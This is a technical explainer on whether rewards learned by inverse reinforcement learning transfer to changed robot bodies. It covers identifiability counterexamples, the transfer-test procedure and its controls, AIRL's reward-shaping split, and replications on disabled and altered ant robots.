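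Now change the dynamics so that action 0 keeps the agent in state 0, while action 1 takes it to state 1, from which it never leaves. In state 0, a policy trained with the true reward moves to state 1 on 79 per cent of steps. A policy trained with the reversed reward stays in state 0 on 96 per cent of steps. With γ = 0.9 and an equal chance of starting in either state, the reversed reward costs about 4.81 in return, including the entropy bonus, out of an attainable 16.2. This is the loss that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report. (Their formula for the new dynamics has states 0 and 1 the other way round in the condition for reaching state 0, which would give a loss of only about 1.1. The reported figure matches the dynamics described here.)

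The theorem also fails when the agent can influence its surroundings, as another constructed example shows. A robot can be on the left, in the middle or on the right. A jump lands it on the left or the right with equal probability, and a step puts it in the middle. Being on the right earns 1, and the other positions earn nothing. Jumping is therefore better than stepping, and the expert usually jumps.

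All three positions are linked. If the left earned 1 instead of the right, a jump would still earn half a point on average and a step nothing, so the optimal policy would be the same. But on a body whose jumps always land on the left and whose steps always lead to the right, a robot trained to seek the left would mostly jump and earn nothing, because the true reward is on the right.

#### Published corrections

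*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that decomposability alone does not make a reward identifiable. If an agent has only one available action, which may lead to any state, then all states are linked, but watching the agent reveals nothing about its reward. The paper also uses a version of the alternating-state argument to show that decomposability is necessary in general.

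Gleave and Toyer restrict the theorem to deterministic dynamics. Their proof begins with the general case and adds the restriction where equal averages are no longer enough. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) also treats random transitions separately and requires an additional completeness condition for them.

Another proposed fix does not exclude the two-state counterexample. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces decomposability with the condition that rank(P − I) = |S| − 1, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities, I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. In the two-state example, P − I has the rows (−0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, −0.75). One row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 1, as the condition requires, but the policy is still consistent with both the true reward and its reverse.

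The equation in the proof of Theorem 5.1 suggests a condition that does ensure that f is constant. In any state, two actions give the same average of f over next states only if the differences between their next-state probabilities, multiplied by f, sum to zero. A constant f always meets this requirement, and no other f does if the differences, taken over all states and pairs of actions, span |S| − 1 dimensions.

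On a deterministic body, this condition is equivalent to decomposability. The two-state example fails it because one dimension is needed and all the differences are zero. The jumping robot fails it because two dimensions are needed and there is only one distinct difference, (½, −1, ½). A deterministic body that meets the condition still meets it after a small enough amount of noise is added, because independent differences stay independent when the probabilities change slightly. Some systems with random transitions therefore meet the condition too.

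Fu and colleagues' smallest experiment is consistent with this. They generated random tasks with 16 states, 4 actions and random transition matrices, in which only actions taken from state 0 earned a reward. The state-only version of AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, and that reward produced an optimal policy under a new transition matrix. The state-action version learned a shaped advantage instead, and its policy did only slightly better than random under the new matrix. Each state provides three differences, and the resulting 48 need to span only 15 dimensions. With random transition probabilities they almost certainly will, which would explain why the state-only reward transferred even though the published proof does not cover random transitions.

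## How does a transfer test check a learned reward?

In a transfer test, a new policy learns to control a changed body using only a reward inferred on the original one. If that reward mostly encodes how the old body moved, it will steer the new policy toward the same movements, and the policy will fail. This flaw would not show on the original body because the old movements work there. Fu and colleagues therefore compare the usual practice of evaluating a learned reward in its training environment to testing a model on its training data.

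### The procedure

The test has five steps:

1. Train an expert on the source body with the ground-truth reward, and record demonstrations.
2. Infer a reward from the demonstrations, without access to the ground-truth reward.
3. Freeze the inferred reward.
4. Train a new policy from scratch on the target body, using the frozen reward.
5. Score the new policy with the ground-truth reward.

Researchers have to choose a task whose reward they already know, even though IRL is meant for tasks whose reward nobody can write down.

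Freezing the reward matters most for adversarial methods. If the discriminator kept training on the disabled ant, it could soon distinguish it from the intact ant by posture alone, and the policy would earn reward for resembling the intact ant. The new policy is trained from scratch because one that started with the expert's behavior might succeed or fail due to that behavior rather than the reward.

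Scores also vary by chance. *OPIRL* (2021), which follows the same procedure, uses 20 episodes for each of five random seeds. Averaging over episodes reduces the effect of chance within a run, such as an awkward starting posture, and averaging over seeds does the same for training, where chance can determine whether a policy learns to walk at all.

### What each control isolates

The final score is hard to interpret without comparisons. One useful comparison is the score of the source policy run unchanged on the target body. If that score is high, a reward that merely encourages copying will also pass the test. For example, when the two-legged robot repeats its old commands, it loses 0.6 per cent of the attainable reward after mild damage but 99 per cent after severe damage, so only a test with severe damage would expose such a reward.

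The oracle, which is trained on the true reward, tests whether the body can do the task and the training algorithm can learn it. Ideally, it uses the same algorithm, network and number of training steps as the policy under test. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that judging a reward by the policy it produces can give false negatives, because the algorithm may fail to optimise a correct reward. An oracle catches only some of these cases. A learned reward that differs from the true one only by potential shaping has the same optimal policy, but that policy may be much harder to find, so the algorithm can fail with the learned reward even if it succeeds with the true one.

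*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that it is unclear how much such evaluations depend on the algorithm, the network and the amount of compute. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) retrains policies on corrected rewards and recommends using the same number of training steps as during the correction, because the reward may not remain valid under longer training.

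The floor is the score of a policy that chooses commands at random. With an effort penalty, this floor is often below zero, so a negative score can still be better than chance. Scoring a motionless policy also helps, because standing still avoids the penalty and can beat random commands without achieving anything.

The remaining control trains a new policy with the frozen reward on the source body. Most methods already train a policy alongside the reward, and that policy often does well, but the same reward can fail to train a second policy even on an unchanged body. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) reports such failures for rewards learned from comparisons between pairs of short recordings rather than from demonstrations. On the half-cheetah, giving the original policy more practice raised its own score but lowered the scores of new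 policies trained on the finished reward. The experiments varied this practice between one and eight million steps, with 50 retraining runs for each amount.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the well-practised policy produced mostly recordings of good running. The reward was therefore learned from little data on the transition from poor to good movement, which is where a new policy has to start. In a simpler task with two rooms, the original policy rarely visited one of the rooms, and the reward network sometimes gave spuriously high values there. Some new policies then earned almost nothing. Averaging five reward networks fixed this but had hardly any effect on the original policy, so the fault would not have been visible in the original policy's score.

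In the table below, the oracle passes if it scores far above the random policy, and the other policies pass if they come close to the best known score for that body.

| Learned reward on source | Oracle on target | Old policy on target | Learned reward on target | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | The reward captures something about the task beyond the old behaviour |
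| Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | The reward depends on the old body, is wrong in states new to the target body, or is hard to optimise there |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | The reward cannot train a new policy anywhere, so the test reveals nothing about transfer |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | The task is too hard for this body or algorithm |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | The change is too mild to separate the task from the old behaviour |
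| Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Even a reward for copying should have worked, so training or unfamiliar states are to blame |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass | The success may be luck, and needs more runs or another target body |

Even the first row can be a false positive. Gleave and colleagues imagine an agent that can reach states A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first and C above B. The agent still goes to A, so a transfer test would expose the mistake only if the target body could not reach A.

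*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) found that rewards can "get lucky" in this way even when researchers fit them directly to the true reward on an expert's transitions. In one simple grid task, the learned reward worked, but if the designers had added an object that destroys the goal, the reward would have sent the agent towards that object.

### How AIRL learns a reward

Fu and colleagues designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to produce rewards that survive this test. Like GAIL, AIRL trains a discriminator to tell the expert's behaviour from the policy's, but the discriminator has a fixed form:

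D(s,a,s') = exp(f(s,a,s')) / ( exp(f(s,a,s')) + π(a|s) )

D is the estimated probability that a transition came from the expert. The algorithm already knows π(a|s), the probability that its own policy gives to the action, so training the discriminator adjusts only f. Each round has three parts:

1. Run the current policy and record its transitions.
2. Adjust f to make D high on the expert's transitions and low on the policy's, by minimising −E[log D] over the expert's transitions plus −E[log(1 − D)] over the policy's.
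3. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning, with log D − log(1 − D) as its reward.

Substituting the formula for D into that reward gives

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s,a,s') − log π(a|s)

The average of −log π(a|s) is the policy's entropy, so the policy maximises f plus entropy, the same regularised objective as before. If exp(f) is 0.6 for an action that the policy picks with probability 0.2, then D = 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, and the reward for the action is log 3, or about 1.1. This reward shrinks as the policy picks the action more often, reaching zero when the probability is 0.6 and D is 0.5.

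If training works perfectly, D is 0.5 everywhere in both GAIL and AIRL. But in AIRL, D is 0.5 only if exp(f) equals π(a|s), so f still contains information. It is then the expert's advantage, the reward for copying described in the previous section.

Gleave and Toyer prove that training the discriminator is equivalent to maximum-entropy IRL in undiscounted tasks with deterministic dynamics, provided that f is already the advantage for some reward and the policy is optimal for that reward. Neither condition holds early in training, and the proof does not guarantee that AIRL will eventually satisfy them.

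#### Splitting the reward from the shaping

To separate the task from the old body's behaviour, Fu and colleagues build f from two learned functions:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

The last two terms have the form of potential shaping. If the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s') − V(s), so g can converge to the true reward r, and h to V, the value of acting optimally from each state. Under the conditions in the previous section, this solution is unique up to constants.

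A constructed example shows what the split achieves. A robot in a corridor can step forward, step back or stay, and it earns 1 for each step that begins in the last square. With γ = 0.9 and no entropy bonus, the last square has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the one before it 9, and the one before that 8.1. From this third-last square, stepping forward gives

f = 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0

and staying put gives 0.9 × 8.1 − 8.1 = −0.81. The function f therefore grades every move against the best one. By contrast, g is 1 in the last square and 0 everywhere else, so it marks the goal and contains nothing about the route.

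The split works only because g cannot depend on the action. If it could, g might be 0 for stepping forward and −0.81 for staying, with h equal to zero everywhere. The discriminator would work equally well, but g would record which commands suited the old body.

After training, the new policy receives only g. In principle it could also receive h, because shaping computed from the actual next state is harmless on any body. But h estimates how good each state was for the old body, based only on states in the training data. On a disabled ant, h might well guide the new policy towards postures from which only an intact ant could run.

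AIRL can also have the retraining problem that McKinney and colleagues describe. By the end of training, the policy no longer makes beginners' mistakes, so the discriminator may stop penalising them. A new policy would then get no useful signal early in training. To reduce this effect, Fu and colleagues also train the discriminator on transitions that the policy produced in the previous 20 rounds.

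### Results on random tasks and in the maze

The cleanest test of AIRL is the set of small random tasks described in the previous section, where the state-only reward transferred and the state-action reward did not. Fu and colleagues could compute the optimal policy for each reward exactly, so the training algorithm cannot have caused the state-action reward's failure.

The continuous tasks used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. The experiments compared AIRL with GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method that judges whole trajectories instead of single steps. For policy transfer, they used a GAIL policy from the source environment. All scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

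The table also shows each method's improvement over the GAIL policy's score as a share of the difference between that score and the oracle's. This is ODRL's normalised score with the GAIL policy, instead of a random policy, as the baseline.

| Method | Maze score | Maze share | Disabled ant score | Disabled ant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 98% | 130.3 | 51% |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −6% | −41.4 | 5% |
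| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −55% | −43.4 | 4% |
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −40.2 | −48% | −44.8 | 4% |
| GAIL policy, unchanged | −29.9 | 0% | −58.8 | 0% |
| Oracle (TRPO, true reward) | −8.45 | 100% | 315.5 | 100% |

In the maze, where a wall moves but the agent stays the same, the state-only AIRL reward worked almost as well as the true one and was the only learned reward that consistently led the agent to the goal. Fu and colleagues plotted it over the maze and found little shaping, which fits with the split into g and h working as intended. The state-action rewards sent the agent along the route from training, which the wall now blocked. This behaviour shows that those rewards had encoded the old path, which the score alone would not show.

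### The disabled ant's new gait

The intact ant's best gait carries it sideways. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which repeats the test, explains that an ant without working front legs can't move sideways and has to change its gait. With the state-only AIRL reward, the disabled ant first turns its body and then crawls, using its two hind legs. (The paper describes the ant as facing forwards, whereas the project's web page has it turning around and crawling backwards.)

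This gait is good evidence that the learned reward did not just encode the intact ant's movement. Turning does not bring the ant closer to its destination, and a reward for resembling the intact ant would not have encouraged it. The unchanged GAIL policy, which is close to optimal on the intact ant, did not move the disabled ant forward. The other learned rewards also failed.

### How close to optimal is the result?

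Fu and colleagues write that their learned rewards "still produce optimal or near-optimal behavior" when the dynamics change. This fairly describes the random tasks and the maze, but not the ant, whose score of 130.3 is 41 per cent of the oracle's 315.5. The ant's score is 51 per cent of the way from the GAIL policy's score to the oracle's.

The two percentages differ because they count different scores as 0 per cent. Dividing by the oracle's score treats zero as the worst result, although several methods scored below zero. In the maze, where both scores are negative, the simple ratio would be 104 per cent, even though the learned reward did slightly worse than the oracle. Measuring from the GAIL policy's score avoids this problem, but the percentage then depends on how badly that one policy fails.

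A random policy would be a more neutral floor, but the published results include one only for the intact ant, where it scored −108.1. Using that score for the disabled ant would raise the share to 56 per cent, though a random policy may score differently there because the same commands have different effects. In all three calculations, the result is roughly half of what the oracle achieved.

The oracle's score also depends on how well TRPO trained it. If a stronger algorithm scored higher on the same body, 130.3 would be a smaller share of the attainable score.

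The same average over five runs can also come from very different outcomes. All five ants might have crawled at a moderate speed, or two or three might have matched the oracle while the others failed completely. If each failed run scored −41.4, the state-action score, two successes would give an average of 101 and three would give 173, and the reported average lies between them. The learned reward would be a mediocre guide to the task in the first case, but in the second it would often be an excellent one, and the problem would be unreliable training.

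#### Why the other rewards failed

The other learned rewards did not all score low for the same reason. On the intact ant, the policy that GAN-GCL trained alongside its reward scored 461, compared with 1,538 for the expert. Because that policy had not learned the original task well, the reward's low score on the disabled ant is weak evidence about transfer.

The policy trained with state-action AIRL did much better on the intact ant. Its reward may have failed on the disabled ant because it encoded the old body's dynamics, as the theory predicts. But this policy was trained while the reward was still being learned, and the published results don't show whether the finished reward could train a new policy on the intact ant. Without that control, we cannot rule out that the reward fails to train new policies even on the original body, the kind of failure McKinney and colleagues found. The missing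 control matters less for the state-only reward, because it trained a new policy on a harder body.

### Simple rewards and worse imitation

In the control tasks, g was linear, a weighted sum of the measurements in the state, which may have helped it transfer. Forward speed is one of the measurements in Gymnasium's ant, so a linear g can represent the main part of the true reward by giving speed a large weight.

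A linear g is also bad at representing a gait. It can reward the ant for holding a hinge at a particular angle, but not for swinging one leg forward while another swings back, because that depends on the combination of two measurements. Much of the old behaviour therefore had to go into h, which the new policy never received. The state-only restriction and the linear form both limit how much of the old behaviour g can represent, and the ant experiment does not separate their effects.

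Some tasks would be harder to reward with a weighted sum of the measurements. Keeping the torso between two heights, for example, needs a reward that is high in the middle of the range and low on both sides, which a weighted sum can't provide unless one of the measurements already encodes it. McKinney and colleagues list a similar concern as a limitation of their experiments, because the half-cheetah's true reward is essentially linear in the inputs to their reward network.

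Policies trained with state-only rewards also imitated the expert less well on the unaltered ant and half-cheetah. The next table shows where AIRL's policies scored between a random policy and the expert on four robots.

| Unaltered robot | State-only reward | State-action reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 91% | 95% |
| Swimmer | 97% | 99% |
| Ant | 73% | 82% |
| Half-cheetah | 67% | 101% |

The state-only method fell well short of the expert even on the intact ant. Part of its shortfall on the disabled ant may therefore come from what the reward failed to capture, rather than from the change of body. Someone who judged the two versions only on the original robots would have picked the state-action version, which failed the transfer test.

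### Comparing rewards without training a policy

Since the designers of a transfer test know the true reward, they can also compare the learned reward with it directly, so the training algorithm can't affect the result. Two rewards can differ by potential shaping or by a positive factor and still have the same optimal policies on every body, so simply subtracting one from the other would not work.

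Gleave and colleagues' *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC) removes both kinds of difference. It first converts each reward R to a standard form:

C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[ γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S') ]

Here S and S' are randomly drawn states and A is a randomly drawn action. If R contains a potential, the added terms cancel it. For example, raising Φ(s) lowers R(s,a,s') and raises −R(s,A,S') by the same amount. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen collection of transitions, and defines their distance as

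√((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones.

The choice of transitions matters a great deal when the question is about a new body. In the three-state example from the previous section, the true reward comes from leaving A or B, but the learned reward comes from choosing action a or b in S. If the random states and actions are equally likely, the true reward's standard form depends only on whether the next state is A or B, while the learned reward's standard form is the learned reward itself. The distance between them can then take any of these values:

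| Transitions in the comparison | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original dynamics: a leads to A, b leads to B | 1 | 0 |
| Every combination of state, action and next state | 0 | 0.71 |
| Changed dynamics: a leads to B, b leads to A | −1 | 1 |

The learned reward looks perfect on transitions from the original dynamics, but it leads to the worst possible choice once the actions swap. Gleave and colleagues recommend using a broad range of plausible transitions, and often collect them with a policy that acts at random. Random actions on the source body would not be enough here, because every transition would still follow the original dynamics.

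With suitable transitions, a small distance limits how much a policy can lose, even on a body that nobody has tested. If R is the true reward and D the EPIC distance, the loss in return from optimising the learned reward is at most

16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ measures the typical size of the true reward. K is large if the two optimal policies often make transitions that are rare in the comparison. With γ = 0.99, K = 1 and rewards of size 1, the bound is 1,600 × D. Returns in such a task can differ by at most 200, so the bound is useful only when D is below about 0.125.

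A learned reward may still work on the target body even if its distance from the true reward is large. For example, if a body's commands have no effect, every policy earns the same return, whatever reward it was trained on. Only training a policy on the target body shows how much the difference between rewards lowers the return there.

Training a policy on the learned reward can take a lot of computation. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) skips this step because its tasks are so long that finding an optimal policy is impractical. Instead, it measures how closely the learned reward's ranking of a large, varied set of trajectories matches the true reward's ranking. To check a reward for a damaged robot, that set would have to include trajectories from the damaged robot.

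## Have the disabled-ant results held up?

Later studies have repeated the disabled-ant test with other methods and other bodies, and the main finding has held up. Training on a learned reward has usually gotten an altered ant to move forward when a copied policy could not. But two groups could not get AIRL itself to work, and a closely related method failed on the disabled ant. The highest scores relative to an oracle came from rewards that depend on the action, which should be avoided according to the theory behind AIRL.

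### A successful repetition

*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduces a method called EAIRL and compares it with AIRL on an ant whose front legs don't work. The oracle is an expert trained with TRPO on the true reward. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Reward used on the disabled ant | Inputs to the reward | Score | Share of oracle's score |
|---|---|---|---|
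| True reward (oracle) | State and action | 432.7 | 100% |
| EAIRL | State and action | 348.4 | 81% |
| AIRL | State | 175.5 | 41% |
| AIRL | State and action | 46.1 | 11% |

The state-only AIRL reward reached 41 per cent of the oracle's score, the same share as in Fu and colleagues' experiment. This is good evidence that the original result was real, because researchers promoting a rival method had no reason to overstate AIRL's performance.

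Fu and colleagues reported an average that could have hidden a mixture of excellent and failed runs. In the repetition, the standard deviation was 27, so none of the five runs can have scored above about 230, and the reward produced consistently mediocre results. The repetition also shows that transfer does not require a linear reward, which the original had left open. Its reward was a small neural network with two hidden layers instead of a weighted sum.

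The researchers attribute AIRL's shortfall to its state-only reward, which leaves out the effort penalty. In their videos, the ant moves aggressively and sometimes flips over after a few steps. This fits the earlier two-leg example, in which ignoring effort hurt the damaged robot far more than the intact one. They did not test the explanation directly, for example by adding the true effort penalty to AIRL's learned reward.

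### Failures to reproduce AIRL

*f-IRL* reimplemented AIRL with soft actor-critic (SAC) in place of TRPO. On the ordinary ant, this version's average return was slightly below zero with 1, 4 or 16 demonstrations, compared with about 5,900 for the expert. The paper reports this result "even after tremendous tuning". It also could not match Fu and colleagues' score on the disabled ant, so its table uses their published figure of 130.3.

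*OPIRL* reports similar trouble. Its AIRL baseline scored between −44 and 57 on the ordinary ant, where the expert scored 4,875. The researchers attribute this to their limit of a million training steps, which may be too few for AIRL.

These results show that AIRL is hard to train, but they provide little evidence about transfer because the method had already failed on the original ant.

The change of optimiser may be partly responsible. TRPO learns from transitions that the current policy just produced, while SAC also reuses old ones from a *replay buffer*. AIRL's discriminator compares exp(f) with π(a|s), the current policy's probability of taking action a in state s. If an older policy chose the action, that probability may be very different from the one the older policy gave it.

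Arnob, who also combined AIRL with SAC, found that the original version did not work without changes. He tried four variants on the intact ant. The best gave the policy only the learned state reward, without the shaping and entropy terms that AIRL normally adds (SAC supplies its own entropy bonus). The comparison used one random seed, but the differences were large.

### Off-policy AIRL fails on the disabled ant

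Arnob's method, off-policy AIRL, imitated the expert well on the intact ant, where the other SAC versions of AIRL had failed. But when Arnob used the learned state-only reward to train Fu and colleagues' disabled ant, the ant did not learn to move forward. The same method solved the maze with the shifted wall, though its results varied widely between runs.

Arnob tried a different policy network, hoping that a new body would need only a new combination of old skills. The network combined several small networks, called *primitives*, by multiplying their probability distributions, while a gating network set the weight of each. In the maze, the primitives had to be retrained along with the gating network. The method still failed on the disabled ant.

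Arnob suggests that the altered ant's proportions may have favoured AIRL, because it has two enlarged legs as well as two shrunken ones. He calls for experiments on more varied bodies before drawing a conclusion. But he took his environments from Fu and colleagues, so the same proportions should have helped his method too.

His own reference scores also show that the damage did not prevent SAC from learning to control the ant. With the true reward, SAC averaged 1,089 on the disabled ant and 2,430 on the healthy one, over ten seeds each. The damage therefore lowered the attainable score by more than half.

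The learned reward may have been at fault, or the way Arnob retrained the policy, or both. He describes retraining a policy that had already learned the original task, and says such a policy does not explore much. A policy trained on the intact ant may strongly favour commands that rely on the front legs. If it rarely produces other commands, retraining may never find the crawling gait, even with a perfect reward.

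In the maze, Arnob reduced this problem by starting each episode from a state that an expert had reached after up to 100 steps. This improved the scores and made them more consistent. He reported results for this technique only in the maze, so they don't show whether better exploration would have improved the ant's scores.

Two more experiments could help show whether the learned reward or the old policy caused the failure. The first would train a new policy on the disabled ant with the learned reward, and if it succeeded, the reward would be sound. The second would retrain the intact ant's policy on the disabled ant with the true reward. If that failed, the old policy would be enough to explain the original failure. Without these experiments, Arnob's result is evidence against his whole procedure but only weak evidence against the reward.

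### What the f-IRL scores show

The method in *f-IRL* learns a state-only reward by matching how often the expert visits each state. Each round has three parts:

1. Train the policy to maximise the current reward plus entropy.
2. Train a classifier to estimate the ratio ρ_E(s)/ρ_θ(s), where ρ_E and ρ_θ are the frequencies with which the expert and the policy visit state s.
3. Adjust the reward to bring the two sets of frequencies closer together.

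The third part follows the gradient

∇L = (1/αT) · cov( Σ h(ρ_E(s)/ρ_θ(s)), Σ ∇r(s) )

Both sums run over the T states of a trajectory, the covariance is taken across trajectories, and α is the weight on entropy. Because h decreases as the ratio rises, gradient descent raises the reward of trajectories with many states that the expert visits more often than the policy does.

Unlike the discriminator in GAIL, this reward does not become flat when the policy matches the expert. The researchers checked this by training fresh policies with the finished reward on the original body, a control missing from Fu and colleagues' experiment. On the ordinary ant, these policies reached 82 per cent of the expert's return, compared with 79 per cent for an older method, maximum-entropy IRL. AIRL failed this control on the half-cheetah, where the policy trained alongside the reward reached 19 per cent of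 the expert's return but a fresh one scored slightly below zero.

The disabled-ant comparison is less convincing:

| Reward or policy used on the disabled ant | Published score | Where the score came from |
|---|---|---|
| f-IRL | 141.1 | New experiment |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 145.5 | New experiment |
| AIRL | 130.3 | Fu and colleagues |
| Copied GAIL policy | −29.9 | Fu and colleagues' maze result |
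| True reward | 315.5 | Same figure as Fu and colleagues' |

The GAIL score appears to be a copying error, since Fu and colleagues report −29.9 for the maze and −58.8 for the ant. This does not affect the conclusion, because the copied policy fails by either score.

The choice of oracle matters more. The oracle score of 315.5 is the one Fu and colleagues obtained with TRPO, whereas the new policies were trained with SAC. f-IRL achieved 45 per cent of that score, but its result would be 13 per cent of the 1,089 that Arnob obtained with SAC. The second figure is not a reliable estimate, because the two experiments may have used different settings, but it does show how much the apparent success depends on the oracle.

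The 15-point gap between the three learned rewards is also too small to rank them, particularly since one score came from another laboratory. An appendix to *f-IRL* reports a much higher score of 232.5 for f-IRL and attributes it to extra demonstrations. But that score is the best of several seeds, with up to 50 demonstrations, and the other scores in the comparison did not change. Picking the best seed would raise the score even if the extra demonstrations had no effect. It is also unclear how many demonstrations the main result used, because the appendix gives 16 in one place and 32 in another.

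*Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) repeats the test with a better-matched oracle, trained with SAC on the disabled ant. Each method learns from a single expert trajectory. The study tries transferring the reward, and also tries transferring the data by training the IRL method on the disabled ant with demonstrations from the intact one. Comparing the two kinds of transfer bears directly on the earlier argument for freezing the reward.

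### Enlarged and amputated ants

*OPIRL* tests two other bodies, a Big Ant with doubled legs and an Amputated Ant with two shortened front legs. (The Amputated Ant in *oIRL* has only one.)

The OPIRL method keeps AIRL's discriminator but is designed to learn from a replay buffer. It tries to make the policy's distribution over states and actions, ρ_π, match the expert's, ρ_E. The researchers rewrite the difference between them using the buffer's distribution, ρ_R:

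KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E) = E[ log(ρ_R/ρ_E) ] + KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_R)

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and the average is over the policy's own behaviour. The first term is low when the policy favours actions more typical of the expert than of the buffer. The second term keeps the policy close to behaviour the buffer has data on. Further algebra lets the method estimate the whole objective from stored transitions.

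The table gives average scores over five seeds. DAC is an imitation method based on GAIL, and its row shows how its policy scored on the new body without retraining.

| Reward or policy | Big Ant | Share of oracle's score | Amputated Ant | Share of oracle's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward (oracle) | 5,419 | 100% | 730 | 100% |
| OPIRL | 2,024 | 37% | 622 | 85% |
| f-IRL | 554 | 10% | 463 | 63% |
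| AIRL | −43 | Below zero | −9 | Below zero |
| Copied DAC policy | −4 | Below zero | −39 | Below zero |

The Amputated Ant gives the strongest evidence for OPIRL. OPIRL's standard deviation on that test was only 5, so the reward worked in every run. Like Fu and colleagues' disabled ant, the Amputated Ant had to turn around first, so the reward did more than encode the old gait. The f-IRL result is also useful because a separate group obtained it using the original code.

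On the Big Ant, OPIRL's score had a standard deviation of 1,434, so the reward worked far better in some runs than in others, even though this ant moved the same way as the original. The researchers do not explain why longer legs caused more trouble than shorter ones. One possibility is that the learned reward received measurements outside the range of its training data, because longer legs raise the torso and let it move in ways the normal ant's never did.

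AIRL failed on the Big Ant in both studies that tried it, scoring −11.6 in *oIRL*. It scored 134.3 on that study's Amputated Ant. One shortened leg is a milder injury than two, but the studies also trained AIRL differently, so comparing 134.3 with the −9 in the table does not show how much the difference in injury mattered.

### Why did action-dependent rewards transfer?

EAIRL and OPIRL, which came closest to their oracles, both learn rewards that depend on the state and the action. According to the theory described earlier, such rewards can encode the old body's dynamics. The state-action version of AIRL failed in Fu and colleagues' test in a way consistent with this.

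In its shaping term, this version of AIRL can learn any potential, whereas EAIRL uses an estimate of *empowerment*, which measures how much the agent's choice of action influences the next state. For example, an ant on its feet usually has more influence over where it goes next than one lying on its back. To estimate empowerment, EAIRL trains a network to predict which action led from one state to the next. EAIRL also uses empowerment to train the policy, which is meant to stop the policy from merely fitting the demonstrations.

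This design does not remove the old dynamics in principle. Suppose that training succeeds and f equals the expert's advantage. Let V be the value of each state on the intact ant and Φ its empowerment. On a deterministic body, subtracting EAIRL's shaping term from the advantage leaves

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ(V − Φ)(T(s,a)) − (V − Φ)(s)

The remaining shaping still depends on T, the intact ant's dynamics. It is harmless on every body only if V and Φ differ by a constant, which they need not do because V measures future reward and Φ measures control.

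The experiment still strongly favours EAIRL. On an ordinary ant, the EAIRL and state-action AIRL policies imitated the expert about equally well, scoring 641 and 646 against the expert's 935. On the disabled ant, they scored 348 and 46. Better imitation therefore does not explain EAIRL's better transfer. But EAIRL changes both the potential and the policy's training, and the comparison does not show which change helped.

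Early stopping may partly explain OPIRL's results. The researchers trained the transferable rewards for 500,000 steps, instead of the million they used for imitation, to avoid fitting the reward too closely to the current policy. McKinney and colleagues' half-cheetah results also suggest that long training can harm a reward.

These successes are consistent with the theorems, which cover every possible dynamics, whereas an ant test checks only one or two new bodies. A reward can contain some of the old dynamics and still favour forward movement strongly enough to pass the test. An action-dependent reward can also represent the effort penalty, an advantage the theorems exclude by assuming that the true reward depends only on state. On a moderately altered ant, this advantage may matter more than a guarantee that extends to dynamics that will never arise in practice.

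### Why scores from different papers cannot be ranked

The oracle scores alone show that the studies did not use the same yardstick.

| Study | Altered ant | Algorithm trained on the true reward | Oracle's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Front legs disabled and shrunk | TRPO | 315.5 |
| *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Front legs disabled | TRPO | 432.7 |
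| Arnob | Fu and colleagues' disabled ant | SAC | 1,089 |
| *OPIRL* | Front legs shortened | SAC | 729.9 |
| *OPIRL* | All legs doubled | SAC | 5,419.4 |

Arnob's oracle scored more than three times as much as Fu and colleagues' on what should be the same body. SAC may have found a much better gait than TRPO did. If so, the original test made AIRL look closer to the best possible behaviour than it was. Longer episodes would also raise the score, even if the ant moved no faster.

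The rewards used for scoring may differ too. Under Gymnasium's default reward, an ant that stands still for 1,000 steps earns about 1,000 from the bonus for staying upright. Three of the oracles scored well below that. Since a competent algorithm should at least learn to stand still, those tests probably used shorter episodes or a reward without the bonus.

Dividing by the oracle's score makes results easier to compare within a study, but separate studies still aren't equivalent. EAIRL's 81 per cent and OPIRL's 85 per cent were measured on ants with different injuries. EAIRL's oracle also used TRPO, and a stronger optimiser might have raised the oracle's score and lowered EAIRL's share. The amount of expert data varies from a single trajectory in the 2022 maximum-likelihood study to 50 in Arnob's. A fair ranking would need the same body file, scoring reward and training budget for every method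 and the oracle.

### Learning from ants with different injuries

Each reward discussed so far was learned from an expert with one body. *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (Gui and Doshi, 2025) instead uses demonstrations from experts with at least two different bodies. Its method, TraIRL, can learn a reward from two ants, each with a different pair of legs disabled, and use it to train a third ant with another pair disabled.

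Gui and Doshi argue that a reward should focus on the torso. The three ants have different legs disabled, so their legs move differently, but their torsos pass through mostly the same states as the ants travel forward. A reward based on the torso therefore doesn't have to depend on which legs propel the ant.

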